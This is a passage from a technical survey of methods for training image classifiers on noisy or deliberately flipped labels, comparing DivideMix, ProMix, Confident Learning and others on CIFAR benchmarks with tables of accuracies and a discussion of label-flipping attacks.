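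Suppose a photo of a cat has the label "dog", and after a few epochs the running average is 90 percent cat and 10 percent dog. If the current prediction is the same, p·t is 0.82 and log(1 − p·t) is −1.71. If the network memorises the label and switches to 10 percent cat and 90 percent dog, p·t drops to 0.18 and the logarithm rises to −0.20. Memorising the label lowers the cross-entropy by 2.2, but with λ = 3 it raises the extra term by 4.5, so the total loss goes up. This works only if the running average gives the right class the higher probability before memorisation begins. If the network fits the wrong label first, the same term keeps the prediction close to that label. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the early learning of clean samples as the assumption behind ELR+, a version of ELR with two networks.

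DivideMix treats suspect examples as unlabelled images instead of discarding them. It starts with a warm-up of ten epochs (30 on CIFAR-100), in which two networks train normally on all the data. Before each later epoch, it computes every example's loss under each network and fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to these losses, which describes them as a blend of two bell curves, one for small losses and one for large ones. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each curve and using these estimates to update each curve's centre, width and share of the examples. The final probability that an example belongs to the small-loss curve is its clean probability, w. Examples with a w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest lose them.

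For instance, suppose that the losses, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, produce a small-loss curve with a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 80 percent of the examples. The large-loss curve has a mean of 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other 20 percent. The height of each curve at a loss ℓ is proportional to

(share / standard deviation) × exp[−(ℓ − mean)² / (2 × standard deviation²)],

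and w is the height of the small-loss curve divided by the sum of the two heights.

| Loss | Height of small-loss curve | Height of large-loss curve | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.85 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The cut-off is a loss of 0.36, so the examples with losses of 0.2 and 0.3 keep their labels and the one with a loss of 0.4 does not. Suppose the small-loss curve represents the correct labels and the large-loss curve the wrong ones. In a training set of 50,000 with 10,000 wrong labels, the split would discard about 165 correct labels and keep about 470 wrong ones. The noise rate would fall from 20 percent in the full set to about 1.2 percent among the remaining labels.

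Each network trains on the split computed from its partner's losses. For images that keep their labels, the training target is w times the recorded label plus 1 − w times the network's own prediction, so for the example with a loss of 0.3 the recorded label gets 89 percent of the weight. For images without labels, the target is the average of both networks' predictions on randomly altered copies of the image. DivideMix then shifts both kinds of target closer to their most likely class and blends pairs of images along with their targets, a technique called MixUp. At test time it averages the two networks' predictions.

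In *ProMix*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2022) argued that such splits leave too many correct labels unused. ProMix first selects the examples with the smallest losses within each class, because losses in easy and hard classes may not be comparable. It then adds every example whose label the network predicts with high confidence (at least 99 percent on CIFAR-10). At a nominal noise rate of 20 percent, the first step selects 3,500 of the roughly 5,000 examples that carry each label. About 4,100 of those 5,000 labels are correct, which leaves at least 600 for the second step to find. Images outside the selection get guessed labels, but these train a separate output layer that ProMix later discards, so wrong guesses don't train the layer that produces the next guesses.

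SOP, another method from 2022, gives every training example its own correction variables and has no selection step. It compares each label with the network's prediction plus the correction. The corrections start near zero, and SOP sets them up so that most stay there. If an example is mislabelled, its correction can grow to account for the wrong label, so the network doesn't have to memorise that label. SOP drops the corrections at test time.

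All of these methods act during training, but a developer who discovers the problem later can try to repair the finished model. *SAP*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Kodge and colleagues, describes one way to do this. The method selects a small set of training examples on which the model has a low loss and treats them as correctly labelled. It then finds the main directions in which the model's internal activations vary on these examples and projects the weights onto those directions to suppress what the model learned from wrong labels. The paper reports improvements of up to 6 percent on CIFAR data with 25 percent wrong labels. This repair takes much less computation than retraining, but it also relies on low losses to identify correct labels. By the end of training, a network may have memorised many wrong labels, and those examples then have low losses too.

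### Accuracy under symmetric flips

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares standard training and eleven noisy-label methods on the same 18-layer network. The paper is mainly about an attack, but it also tests symmetric flips for comparison. Labels were flipped only to other classes, so the nominal and actual noise rates are the same. The table gives the best and last clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for standard training and five of the methods.

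| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.2 / 82.6 | 79.9 / 64.8 | 69.8 / 41.4 | 43.0 / 17.2 |
| Co-teaching (2018) | 89.2 / 89.0 | 84.8 / 84.7 | 58.3 / 58.0 | 21.8 / 21.1 |
| ELR (2020) | 92.9 / 89.4 | 91.3 / 87.8 | 88.0 / 85.7 | 54.7 / 46.7 |
| DivideMix (2020) | 96.2 / 96.0 | 95.1 / 94.7 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 82.0 / 81.6 |
| SOP (2022) | 96.2 / 96.1 | 95.6 / 95.5 | 94.8 / 94.7 | 89.9 / 89.8 |
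| ProMix (2022) | 97.4 / 97.3 | 97.0 / 96.9 | 90.8 / 90.7 | 61.2 / 52.3 |

The last accuracy of standard training falls from 82.6 percent at a noise rate of 20 percent to 64.8 percent at a noise rate of 40 percent. At every noise rate, this accuracy is close to the share of correct labels, and the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes follow the same pattern. A network that has memorised its training set seems to classify a new image roughly as if it had copied the label of a similar training image, and under random flips that label is correct with probability 1 − η.

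At 20 percent, all five methods do better than standard training, and the three most accurate are still at their peak when training ends. Only part of their advantage comes from handling wrong labels. With correct labels, ordinary training typically brings a network of this kind to about 95 percent accuracy. DivideMix and ProMix exceed that with a fifth of their labels wrong, so some of their components would evidently help on clean data too. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, MixUp alone, which does not try to identify wrong labels, had a best accuracy of 95.6 percent at a nominal 20 percent, compared with 86.8 for ordinary training. Its last accuracy was 92.3 percent, so it only partly prevented memorisation.

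Li and colleagues also removed parts of DivideMix to see which ones matter. A single network that split the data by its own losses and then applied an existing semi-supervised method reached 94.1 percent, two points below the full version. They chose the weight on the loss for unlabelled images separately for each noise rate. At 20 percent noise on CIFAR-10 it was zero, so those images affected training mainly by being blended with labelled ones. At this noise rate, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing wrong labels rather than from making full use of the images they belonged to.

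Correcting the loss with a transition matrix has good theoretical support but barely improved accuracy in the same tests. A version that applies the matrix to the model's predictions matched ordinary training's best accuracy of 86.8 percent, and its last accuracy was 83.1 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for ordinary training.

The ranking changes at higher noise rates. Co-teaching falls below the best accuracy of standard training at 60 percent, and ProMix drops from first place to third. Zhang and colleagues measured 61.2 percent accuracy for ProMix with 80 percent of the labels wrong. Xiao and colleagues, who developed ProMix, report a best accuracy of 93.4 percent at a nominal 90 percent, which makes 81 percent of the labels wrong. The noise is almost the same, so the 32-point gap must come from the implementation or the settings, such as the share of examples selected in ProMix's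 first step. At a nominal 20 percent, the two papers' results differ by only 0.3 points and are more dependable.

CIFAR-100 is harder because each class has fewer examples. With 20 percent wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues measured best accuracies of 61.4 percent for standard training, 62.8 for co-teaching, 72.3 for ELR, 77.4 for both DivideMix and SOP, and 80.0 for ProMix. Co-teaching gained only 1.4 points over standard training, while the later methods gained 11 to 19. With 80 percent wrong labels, standard training reached 19.9 percent, co-teaching 7.7 and SOP 63.1.

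### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The best older methods already exceed 96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this noise rate, so there is little room for improvement. Newer work has instead tried to make training more efficient or to drop some of the assumptions.

ANTIDOTE, the reweighting method of Birrell and Ebrahimi, needs only one network. In the version they used for their main comparisons, each example's weight is proportional to exp(−loss/λ), and λ is recalculated throughout training to stay within the method's limit. Suppose λ is 1 and a batch has four examples with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 3. If the weights average one, the first four examples each get a weight of 1.23 and the fifth gets 0.07. A correctly labelled example that the network fits badly early on can regain its weight later.

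With 20 percent symmetric flips on CIFAR-10, ANTIDOTE reached a final accuracy of 90.3 percent, averaged over three runs. Cross-entropy reached 75.5 percent, and the best competing loss 89.3. These figures are lower than DivideMix's, but Birrell and Ebrahimi used a different set-up, in which even correct labels gave only 91.9 percent with ANTIDOTE and 90.5 with cross-entropy. The flips lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with ANTIDOTE and by 15 with cross-entropy. Training with ANTIDOTE takes only slightly longer than with cross-entropy, whereas DivideMix trains two networks.

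Shi and colleagues designed conformal margin risk minimisation to be added to existing losses. It uses the margin, which is the model's confidence in the recorded label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the model is 70 percent confident that a photo shows a cat and 20 percent confident that it shows a dog, the margin is 0.5 when the recorded label is "cat" and −0.5 when it is "dog". In each batch, the method sets a cut-off so that a chosen fraction of the examples have margins below it. The added term then rewards larger margins, mostly on the examples above the cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with 20 percent class-dependent noise, margins were mostly positive for correct labels and mostly negative for wrong ones.

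The method improved accuracy by up to 3.39 percent across five base methods and six benchmarks, and it did no harm when all the labels were correct. It makes no assumption about how the labels went wrong, but a low margin is useful only if it tends to indicate a wrong label. The learning bound of Shi and colleagues holds for arbitrary label noise, but it includes a term for the difference between the noisy and clean distributions, so it doesn't guarantee high accuracy when that difference is large. The method is called "conformal" because of how it computes the cut-off, but it doesn't guarantee individual predictions.

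Other recent work assumes that the developer has some trustworthy labels. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) keeps the correct labels on 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images. Learning to repair labels requires pairs of wrong and right labels, but these images have only the right ones. The method therefore trains a second output layer to predict the noisy labels, and uses it to simulate the labels that the clean images might have received. A small correction network then learns to recover the true label from the simulated one and the image's internal features.

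The correction network relabels the noisy training set, the classifier trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. To keep mistakes from building up, Lin and colleagues blend the original labels with the corrections from every round so far, using the weights that best fit a held-out part of the clean set. They prove that the ideal blend has an expected loss no higher than that of its best component. In practice, the guarantee holds only approximately because they fit the weights on a limited number of clean images. Fitting the correction network and the weights took about 1 percent of the training time.

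Trusted labels are especially useful against poisoning because an attacker who can't change them can't corrupt the standard used to judge the method's corrections. But checking 5,000 labels takes a lot of work, and the set must include the kinds of image that the attacker has mislabelled. Lin and colleagues also tested a smaller set of 1,000 clean CIFAR-100 images, only ten per class.

### Asymmetric flips and the range below 20 percent

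The symmetric tests above start at 20 percent, but asymmetric tests on CIFAR-10 cover lower rates. In the standard scheme, trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, and cats and dogs swap labels. The other five classes keep their correct labels. The reported rate is the share of labels flipped within each affected class, so, as Li and colleagues note, some classes become indistinguishable above 50 percent. Only half of the images belong to the affected classes, so reported rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent mean that 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of all labels are wrong.

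Birrell and Ebrahimi's last accuracies for CIFAR-10 therefore cover the curve up to 20 percent. The table includes generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error.

| Actual noise rate | Type of flip | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 90.5% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| 5% | Asymmetric | 87.0% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| 10% | Asymmetric | 83.8% | 86.2% | 89.9% |
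| 15% | Asymmetric | 79.4% | 80.7% | 88.0% |
| 20% | Asymmetric | 75.3% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| 20% | Symmetric | 75.5% | 86.9% | 90.3% |

Cross-entropy loses about 0.7 points of accuracy for each additional percent of wrong labels, and the drop is already measurable at 5 percent. ANTIDOTE loses accuracy slowly at first and then faster, with drops of half a point at 5 percent, two points at 10, four at 15 and more than seven at 20. There are no comparable measurements for symmetric flips between 0 and 20 percent, but if the accuracy loss were proportional to the noise rate, cross-entropy would lose just under four points at 5 percent and seven or eight at 10.

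The two rows for 20 percent show how much the placement of the wrong labels matters. Cross-entropy ends at almost the same accuracy under both types of flip, but ANTIDOTE loses 1.6 points when the flips are symmetric and 7.3 when they are asymmetric. Generalised cross-entropy beats cross-entropy by more than 11 points under symmetric flips but falls slightly below it under asymmetric ones.

The likely reason is that asymmetric flips produce a much stronger competing label. With 20 percent symmetric flips, 80 percent of deer keep the label "deer" and about 2 percent get each of the nine wrong labels, so the correct label is 36 times as common as any one wrong label. When asymmetric flips make the same share of all labels wrong, 60 percent of deer are labeled "deer" and 40 percent "horse", so the correct label is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one. A method that looks for labels that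 don't fit the general pattern has more trouble when two labels are almost equally common.

Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The table gives best accuracies on CIFAR-10. Assuming their asymmetric flips follow the standard scheme, the actual flip rates are half the reported ones.

| Method | Symmetric, 20% wrong | Asymmetric, about 10% wrong | Asymmetric, about 20% wrong |
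|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.2% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| Co-teaching | 89.2% | 90.7% | 63.1% |
| ELR | 92.9% | 92.4% | 89.4% |
| DivideMix | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| SOP | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 97.0% | 96.1% |

With 20 percent of labels flipped, standard training has the same best accuracy for both types of flip, while every noisy-label method does worse under asymmetric flips. ProMix loses only 1.3 points, but co-teaching loses 26 and falls far below standard training. One possible cause is that co-teaching overestimates the noise rate. If it discards the reported 40 percent of each batch when only 20 percent of the labels are wrong, at least half of the discarded examples are correctly labelled. These would come disproportionately from the affected classes, where losses are larger.

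Negative label smoothing, another method in the comparison, shows the risk of relying on best accuracies. With a reported asymmetric flip rate of 20 percent, its accuracy peaked at 88.3 percent but ended at 65.2 percent, while standard training ended at 87.3 percent.

Using the model's predictions to adjust labels matters more when the flips are asymmetric. In tests by Li and colleagues, removing DivideMix's adjustment of surviving labels lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points at a nominal 20 percent of symmetric flips, but from 93.4 to 87.7 percent at a reported 40 percent of asymmetric flips. Correction with a transition matrix, which barely helped against symmetric flips, raised accuracy at the end of training from 72.3 to 83.1 percent against asymmetric ones.

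On CIFAR-100, Birrell and Ebrahimi create asymmetric noise by moving labels to the next class within the same group of five related classes. This affects every class, so the reported noise rate is the actual share of flipped labels. The final accuracy of a model trained with cross-entropy falls from 70.8 percent with correct labels to 65.1 percent at a noise rate of 10 percent and 58.3 percent at 20 percent. At a noise rate of 40 percent, ANTIDOTE reaches 57.9 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for the best competing loss.

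### What random flips cannot test

Random flips, even asymmetric ones, are scattered among the images of each affected class, so a group of similar images usually keeps more correct labels than wrong ones. An attacker can give such a group more wrong labels than correct ones, as with the hairless cats. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack to make correct and wrong labels hard to tell apart by their losses. High accuracy under random flips is therefore only weak evidence that a method will protect a model against such attacks.

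Experimenters also know how many labels they flipped, and several methods use that number. Co-teaching needs it to decide how much of each batch to keep. Xiao and colleagues set the share of examples in ProMix's first selection to 70, 50, 20 and 10 percent for nominal noise rates of 20, 50, 80 and 90 percent. If a developer used the 70 percent setting when 40 percent of the labels were wrong, spread symmetrically, only 3,000 of the 5,000 examples with each label would be correctly labelled. A selection of 3,500 would then include at least 500 wrong ones, giving the supposedly clean set a noise rate of at least 14 percent.

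A rough guess may be enough, though. Xiao and colleagues kept the share at 50 percent for several sets of human labels, with noise rates from 9 to 40 percent, and got good results. A low share is safer because the second step can add correct labels later. If someone has poisoned the data, however, a developer could have the right figure for the whole dataset and still select mostly wrong labels in the class under attack.

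Tuning can make a method look better than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight on DivideMix's unlabelled loss, and Shi and colleagues used validation data to choose the fraction of examples below their cut-off. Like picking the best epoch, such tuning is reliable only with correct validation labels, which the victim of a poisoning attack may not have.

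The standard benchmarks have classes of equal size, unlike most real datasets. Xiao and colleagues report results on uneven versions of CIFAR-10 with a noise rate of 20 percent. When the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest, DivideMix had a best accuracy of 88.8 percent, compared with 77.9 for ordinary training. At a ratio of 100, DivideMix reached 66.9 percent and ordinary training 61.8. Part of this decline comes from the imbalance itself, which would lower accuracy even with correct labels. But LDAM-DRW, a method built for uneven classes rather than wrong labels, reached 73.2 percent at the same ratio. Networks are slow to fit rare classes, so correctly labelled examples from those classes can have losses as large as mislabelled ones. Small-loss selection then discards the few correct labels that a rare class has.

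## Label errors made by people and by ambiguous inputs

Human annotators make many of their mistakes on images that are hard to recognise, so their wrong labels tend to cluster in some parts of a dataset. This effect is hard to study in most real datasets because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by paying people to relabel CIFAR-10, whose correct labels they already had.

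### CIFAR-10 with labels from crowd workers

Wei and colleagues posted the 50,000 training images on Amazon Mechanical Turk in tasks of ten images. Three workers did each task for a base payment of three cents each, so all 150,000 labels cost $450 before bonuses. Wei and colleagues rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern, and did not use the correct labels to decide which answers to accept.

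The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has five sets of labels. Three "Random" sets each contain one worker's answer per image and have noise rates of 17.2, 18.1 and 17.6 percent. The "Aggregate" set takes the majority answer, or a random one if all three differ, which lowers the rate to 9.0 percent. The "Worst" set uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, and 40.2 percent of its labels are wrong. No ordinary labelling process would produce the Worst set, because it in effect picks the least accurate worker for each image.

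The errors fall on the same images more often than chance would predict. If every image had been equally hard, about 44 percent would have at least one wrong answer, but only 40.2 percent do. Some of this overlap could arise because certain classes, such as trucks and automobiles, are hard to tell apart. To test whether the image itself matters, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar images and compared the errors in each group with random flips at the same class-to-class rates. The human errors varied far more between groups than the random flips did, and a statistical test ruled out chance as the explanation.

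The table gives test accuracies averaged over five runs. The single-worker column also averages over the three Random sets, on which standard training ranged from 85.0 to 86.5 percent. Co-teaching+ is a later variant of co-teaching.

| Method | Correct labels | Majority of three (9.0% wrong) | Single worker (about 17.7% wrong) | Worst (40.2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.9% | 87.8% | 85.5% | 77.7% |
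| Transition-matrix correction | 93.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 79.8% |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.4% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| ELR+ | 95.4% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% |

When people mislabel close to 20 percent of the images, DivideMix loses 0.2 points compared with training on correct labels, while standard training loses more than seven. Paying for three answers per image instead of one adds 2.2 points with standard training but makes no measurable difference with DivideMix. Xiao and colleagues report that ProMix beat the best earlier method by 2.0 points on the Aggregate labels, 2.1 on the first Random set and 3.1 on the Worst labels.

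Wei and colleagues then repeated the training with random flips drawn from the transition matrices of the human labels, which changed only which images in each class were mislabelled. Standard training was 4.5 to 6.0 points more accurate with the random flips than with the labels of single workers, and the gap was 9.0 points for the Worst labels. Networks also memorised the human errors more readily than the random ones, presumably because they confuse the same images that people do, such as a deer that looks like a horse.

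Correcting the loss with a transition matrix did little to close this gap. Models trained with the correction were still 4.3 to 4.9 points less accurate with the single-worker labels than with the matching random flips. The theory predicts this, because a class-level matrix contains no information about which deer are easy to mistake for horses. The gap was less than half a point for DivideMix, and ELR did slightly better with the human labels than with the random ones.

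Human errors don't always reduce accuracy more than random flips do. On CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset in which one worker labeled each image and 40.2 percent of the labels are wrong, accuracy with human errors differed from accuracy with random flips by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Some of the "errors" are defensible. When a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man".

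### Simulated errors near class boundaries

The noise rate in human labels depends on the workers. To control the rate, experimenters simulate instance-dependent noise by giving wrong labels mainly to images near the boundary between two classes. Zhang and colleagues included such noise in their comparison of noisy-label methods, using the same network as in their tests of symmetric flips. These are the best accuracies on CIFAR-10.

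| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Instance-dependent, 20% | Symmetric, 40% | Instance-dependent, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.2% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| Co-teaching | 89.2% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 73.4% |
| ELR | 92.9% | 87.6% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| DivideMix | 96.2% | 92.0% | 95.1% | 85.8% |
| SOP | 96.2% | 90.3% | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 91.3% |

Standard training does about equally well whether or not the label errors depend on the image, but every noisy-label method loses accuracy when they do. At 20 percent noise, DivideMix's lead over standard training shrinks from 11 points to 6.6, and co-teaching's lead almost disappears. At 40 percent, co-teaching is worse than standard training. The methods depend on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones, but that difference is small near a class boundary.

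On CIFAR-100 the benefit is smaller still. With 20 percent instance-dependent noise, standard training reached 70.1 percent, co-teaching 66.2, DivideMix 72.8 and ProMix 76.6.

The simulated errors seem to be harder on DivideMix than real ones. It reached 95.2 percent accuracy with the labels of single workers and 92.6 percent on the Worst set, compared with 92.0 and 85.8 percent at similar rates of simulated noise. The two papers used different networks, but that probably doesn't fully explain a gap of nearly seven points at 40 percent noise. A simulation that puts nearly all its errors at the boundary leaves out the careless mistakes that people also make on easy images, which are the ones small-loss selection catches.

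### Labels from corrupted images

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) introduces CILN, a benchmark that creates ambiguity by degrading correctly labelled images, for example with blur, fog, snow or lower contrast. A pool of classifiers then labels each degraded image, and the answer of one classifier picked at random becomes the training label. An image that is hard for the whole pool therefore usually gets a wrong label.

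For CIFAR-10, the pool has four classifiers of different designs. Fifteen kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity, give 45 settings. Another 30 settings use MNIST, and 15 use Adult, a table of census records where the damage is missing or distorted values. Noise rates in the 90 settings range from 5.9 to 75 percent. Islam and colleagues tested noisy-label methods only on CIFAR-10.

They compared the results with those on PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged images. The table shows clean accuracy, averaged over three runs, for models trained on the original images with the wrong labels from each source.

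| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Standard training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Snow, moderate | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Low contrast, severe | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, moderate | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Pixelation, severe | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
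| Glass blur, moderate | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

The source of the errors makes little difference when about 20 percent of the labels are wrong, and co-teaching does slightly better with the snow labels than with the older benchmark. The source matters much more at 47 to 49 percent, where co-teaching beats standard training on PL-IDN but scores about 16 points lower than standard training when the labels come from low-contrast or noisy images.

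The DivideMix figures are weaker evidence. DivideMix was less accurate than standard training in every setting where Islam and colleagues ran both, including those with about 10 percent wrong labels. Its accuracy of 68.8 percent with 19.4 percent of labels wrong is also far below what Wei and Zhang and their colleagues measured at similar noise rates, which suggests a problem with the implementation or its settings. Still, accuracy fell by about 12 points from PL-IDN to the low-contrast labels within the same set-up.

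Both methods fail when wrong labels no longer have larger losses than correct ones. DivideMix separates correct labels from wrong ones by finding two humps in the distribution of losses, and under severe corruption those humps merge. Islam and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels that suit the damaged image. If heavy noise makes a bird look like a frog among leaves, a network can fit the label "frog" as easily as a correct one.

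That explanation is incomplete, because co-teaching does just as badly on the Gaussian-noise labels when it trains on the original images (44.9 percent), where it never sees a bird that looks like a frog, as when it trains on the damaged ones (44.7 percent). A more general cause is that the wrong labels are concentrated in one class. Gaussian noise raises the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24 percent of the images with that label are frogs. If frogs started at a tenth of the data, "frog" accounts for about half of all the wrong labels. For many birds and deer, "frog" then rivals the correct label, as "horse" does for deer under asymmetric flips. In the high-noise version of PL-IDN, by contrast, no class grew by more than eight percentage points.

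Islam and colleagues also repeated some tests using only images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the damage. Co-teaching still reached only 46.4 percent on the Gaussian-noise labels, compared with 58.7 percent for standard training, so the failure doesn't depend on images that were originally ambiguous.

The settings where co-teaching fails probably don't resemble ordinary human error. Islam and colleagues compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move between classes to make two sets of answers match. The distance was 0.13 for light frost, 0.49 for severe loss of contrast and 0.65 for glass blur. Most human errors are closer to the mild settings, which the methods handle about as well as other noise at the same rate. An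 attacker who controls the labels could label images from many classes as one class without damaging any images.

### Finding wrong labels in existing datasets

Most datasets have no second set of labels to compare with, so auditors have to infer which labels are wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a way to do this from any classifier's predicted probabilities. The method lists suspect examples and estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, without changing the training procedure.

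The method first predicts each example's label using a model that was not trained on that example. It divides the data into four parts, trains on three and predicts the fourth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. This prevents predictions from matching wrong labels merely because the network memorised them.

Next, the method sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples with its label. Suppose that in a set of cat and dog photos, the average is 0.7 for cats and 0.8 for dogs. A photo labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.75 exceeds the cat threshold, so the method counts it as a mislabelled cat. A photo labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it. Separate thresholds matter because networks are often more confident about some classes than others. If an example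 passes several thresholds, the method counts it towards the most probable of those classes.

The counts form a table of given labels against likely true labels. Because the method doesn't count every example, it scales up each row so that its total matches the number of examples with that given label.

| Given label | Counted as cat | Counted as dog | Scaled: cat | Scaled: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
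| Cat (500) | 360 | 40 | 450 | 50 |
| Dog (500) | 30 | 420 | 33 | 467 |

The estimated noise rate is therefore 8.3 percent. The default version discards the examples counted as mislabelled. Other versions use the scaled numbers to decide how many to discard, starting with the most suspicious-looking. The final model trains on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many examples.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under three conditions. Errors must depend only on the true class, each label must be more common among examples of its own class than among those of any other, and the predicted probabilities must stay on the correct side of the thresholds. Human errors violate the first condition, and so does an attacker who relabels 16 of 30 hairless cats as dogs. Three quarters of that data will usually contain more hairless cats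 labelled "dog" than "cat", so a model trained on it may accept the 16 wrong labels and flag the 14 correct ones. Removing those 14 examples would strengthen the attack, because every remaining hairless cat would be labelled "dog".

When the errors do depend only on the class, the method works well. On CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels wrong, using errors generated from random transition matrices, it raised accuracy from 78–79 percent to about 91 percent. With 40 percent wrong, it raised accuracy from about 60 to 87 percent. In one of the 20 percent tests, it found 86 percent of the wrong labels, and 67 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong. At those rates, if 10,000 of 50,000 labels were wrong, discarding the flagged labels would remove about 8,600 wrong ones and 4,200 correct ones, leaving 3.8 percent of the remaining labels wrong.

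A later test in *MISF* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) produced a very different result. The test used RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes, with 20 percent of the labels flipped at random. Confident Learning flagged 60.3 percent of the wrong labels but also 61.8 percent of the correct ones, no better than flagging at random. The model behind the predictions had probably learned very little, and the method relies only on that model's probabilities. Confident Learning was also a baseline for the paper's own method, which starts with a small set of examples known to be correct, so the authors had less reason to tune it. The result still shows that the quality of an audit depends on the classifier used.

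### What audits of public datasets found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used Confident Learning to search ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio for label errors. They showed flagged examples to five Mechanical Turk workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the suspected errors.

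The confirmed error rate ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST to an estimated 10.1 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, and averaged 3.3 percent. The rate was 0.54 percent for the CIFAR-10 test set and 5.8 percent for the validation set of ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. These rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples the algorithm had passed. Errors are more common where labels come straight from the web. Wei and colleagues list estimates of 20 percent for Food-101N, a set of food photos, and 38 percent for Clothing1M, so a noise rate near 20 percent is realistic even without an attacker.

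Many of the false alarms were correct labels on unusual pictures, such as a view of the runway from inside a cockpit, labeled "airplane". For about half of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, most workers agreed on the replacement the algorithm had suggested. The rest were less simple, because workers saw both the labeled object and the suggested one, saw neither, or could not agree. The earlier Confident Learning study noted that the ImageNet training set contains the class "maillot" twice.

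Errors in test data also distort the choice between models. On the mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks, and matched the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6 percentage points, an 18-layer network would beat a 50-layer one on the corrected labels. They found 54 errors among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, too few to explain the large differences between methods on that dataset. But a developer whose test labels come from the same source as the training labels could select the model that best reproduces that source's mistakes or the labels an attacker has flipped.

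### Deliberate mislabelling

An audit can show that a label is wrong but usually not why. None of the studies in this section reports a confirmed case of someone mislabelling data to damage a deployed system. The closest case is the workers whom Wei and colleagues rejected for patterned answers, who were probably trying to finish quickly. Zhang and colleagues trace label-flipping attacks back to Barreno and colleagues, who labelled legitimate emails as spam in 2010, but this was security research, not an account of a real campaign.

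The operator of a spam filter would be best placed to detect a campaign of false reports, because it can see which accounts sent them and when. Public datasets seldom include that information, so the absence of confirmed cases in these studies is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Observed error rates also cannot show how many labels a real attacker would manage to change, or which ones.

CIFAR-10N can be used to estimate how well repeated labelling would protect against a single malicious worker. Suppose one of the three workers on an image always gives a wrong answer and the other two make independent mistakes at the usual rate of about 17.7 percent. The other two are both right, and outvote the attacker, 68 percent of the time. If all three answers differ, one is chosen at random. The final label is then wrong in 22 to 32 percent of cases, depending on how often an honest mistake matches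 the attacker's answer. The attacker could raise this rate by targeting images that other people also get wrong.

The three workers who labelled each CIFAR-10N image agreed on 60.3 percent of the images, and 99 percent of those unanimous labels were correct. Agreement protects against false labels only if the three answers come from different people, because a labelling firm that supplied all three could make a false label unanimous.

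## Experiments with flips chosen to do damage

Unlike random flips and ordinary human mistakes, an attacker's flips are chosen to harm the model. The attacker has to work out which flips will do the most damage, and that depends on how the victim's model reacts to each change. Researchers first studied this problem for simple classifiers, which train so quickly that an attacker can try thousands of flips. Attacks on deep networks came later and need a way to choose flips that takes less computation than testing so many.

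### Attacks on linear classifiers

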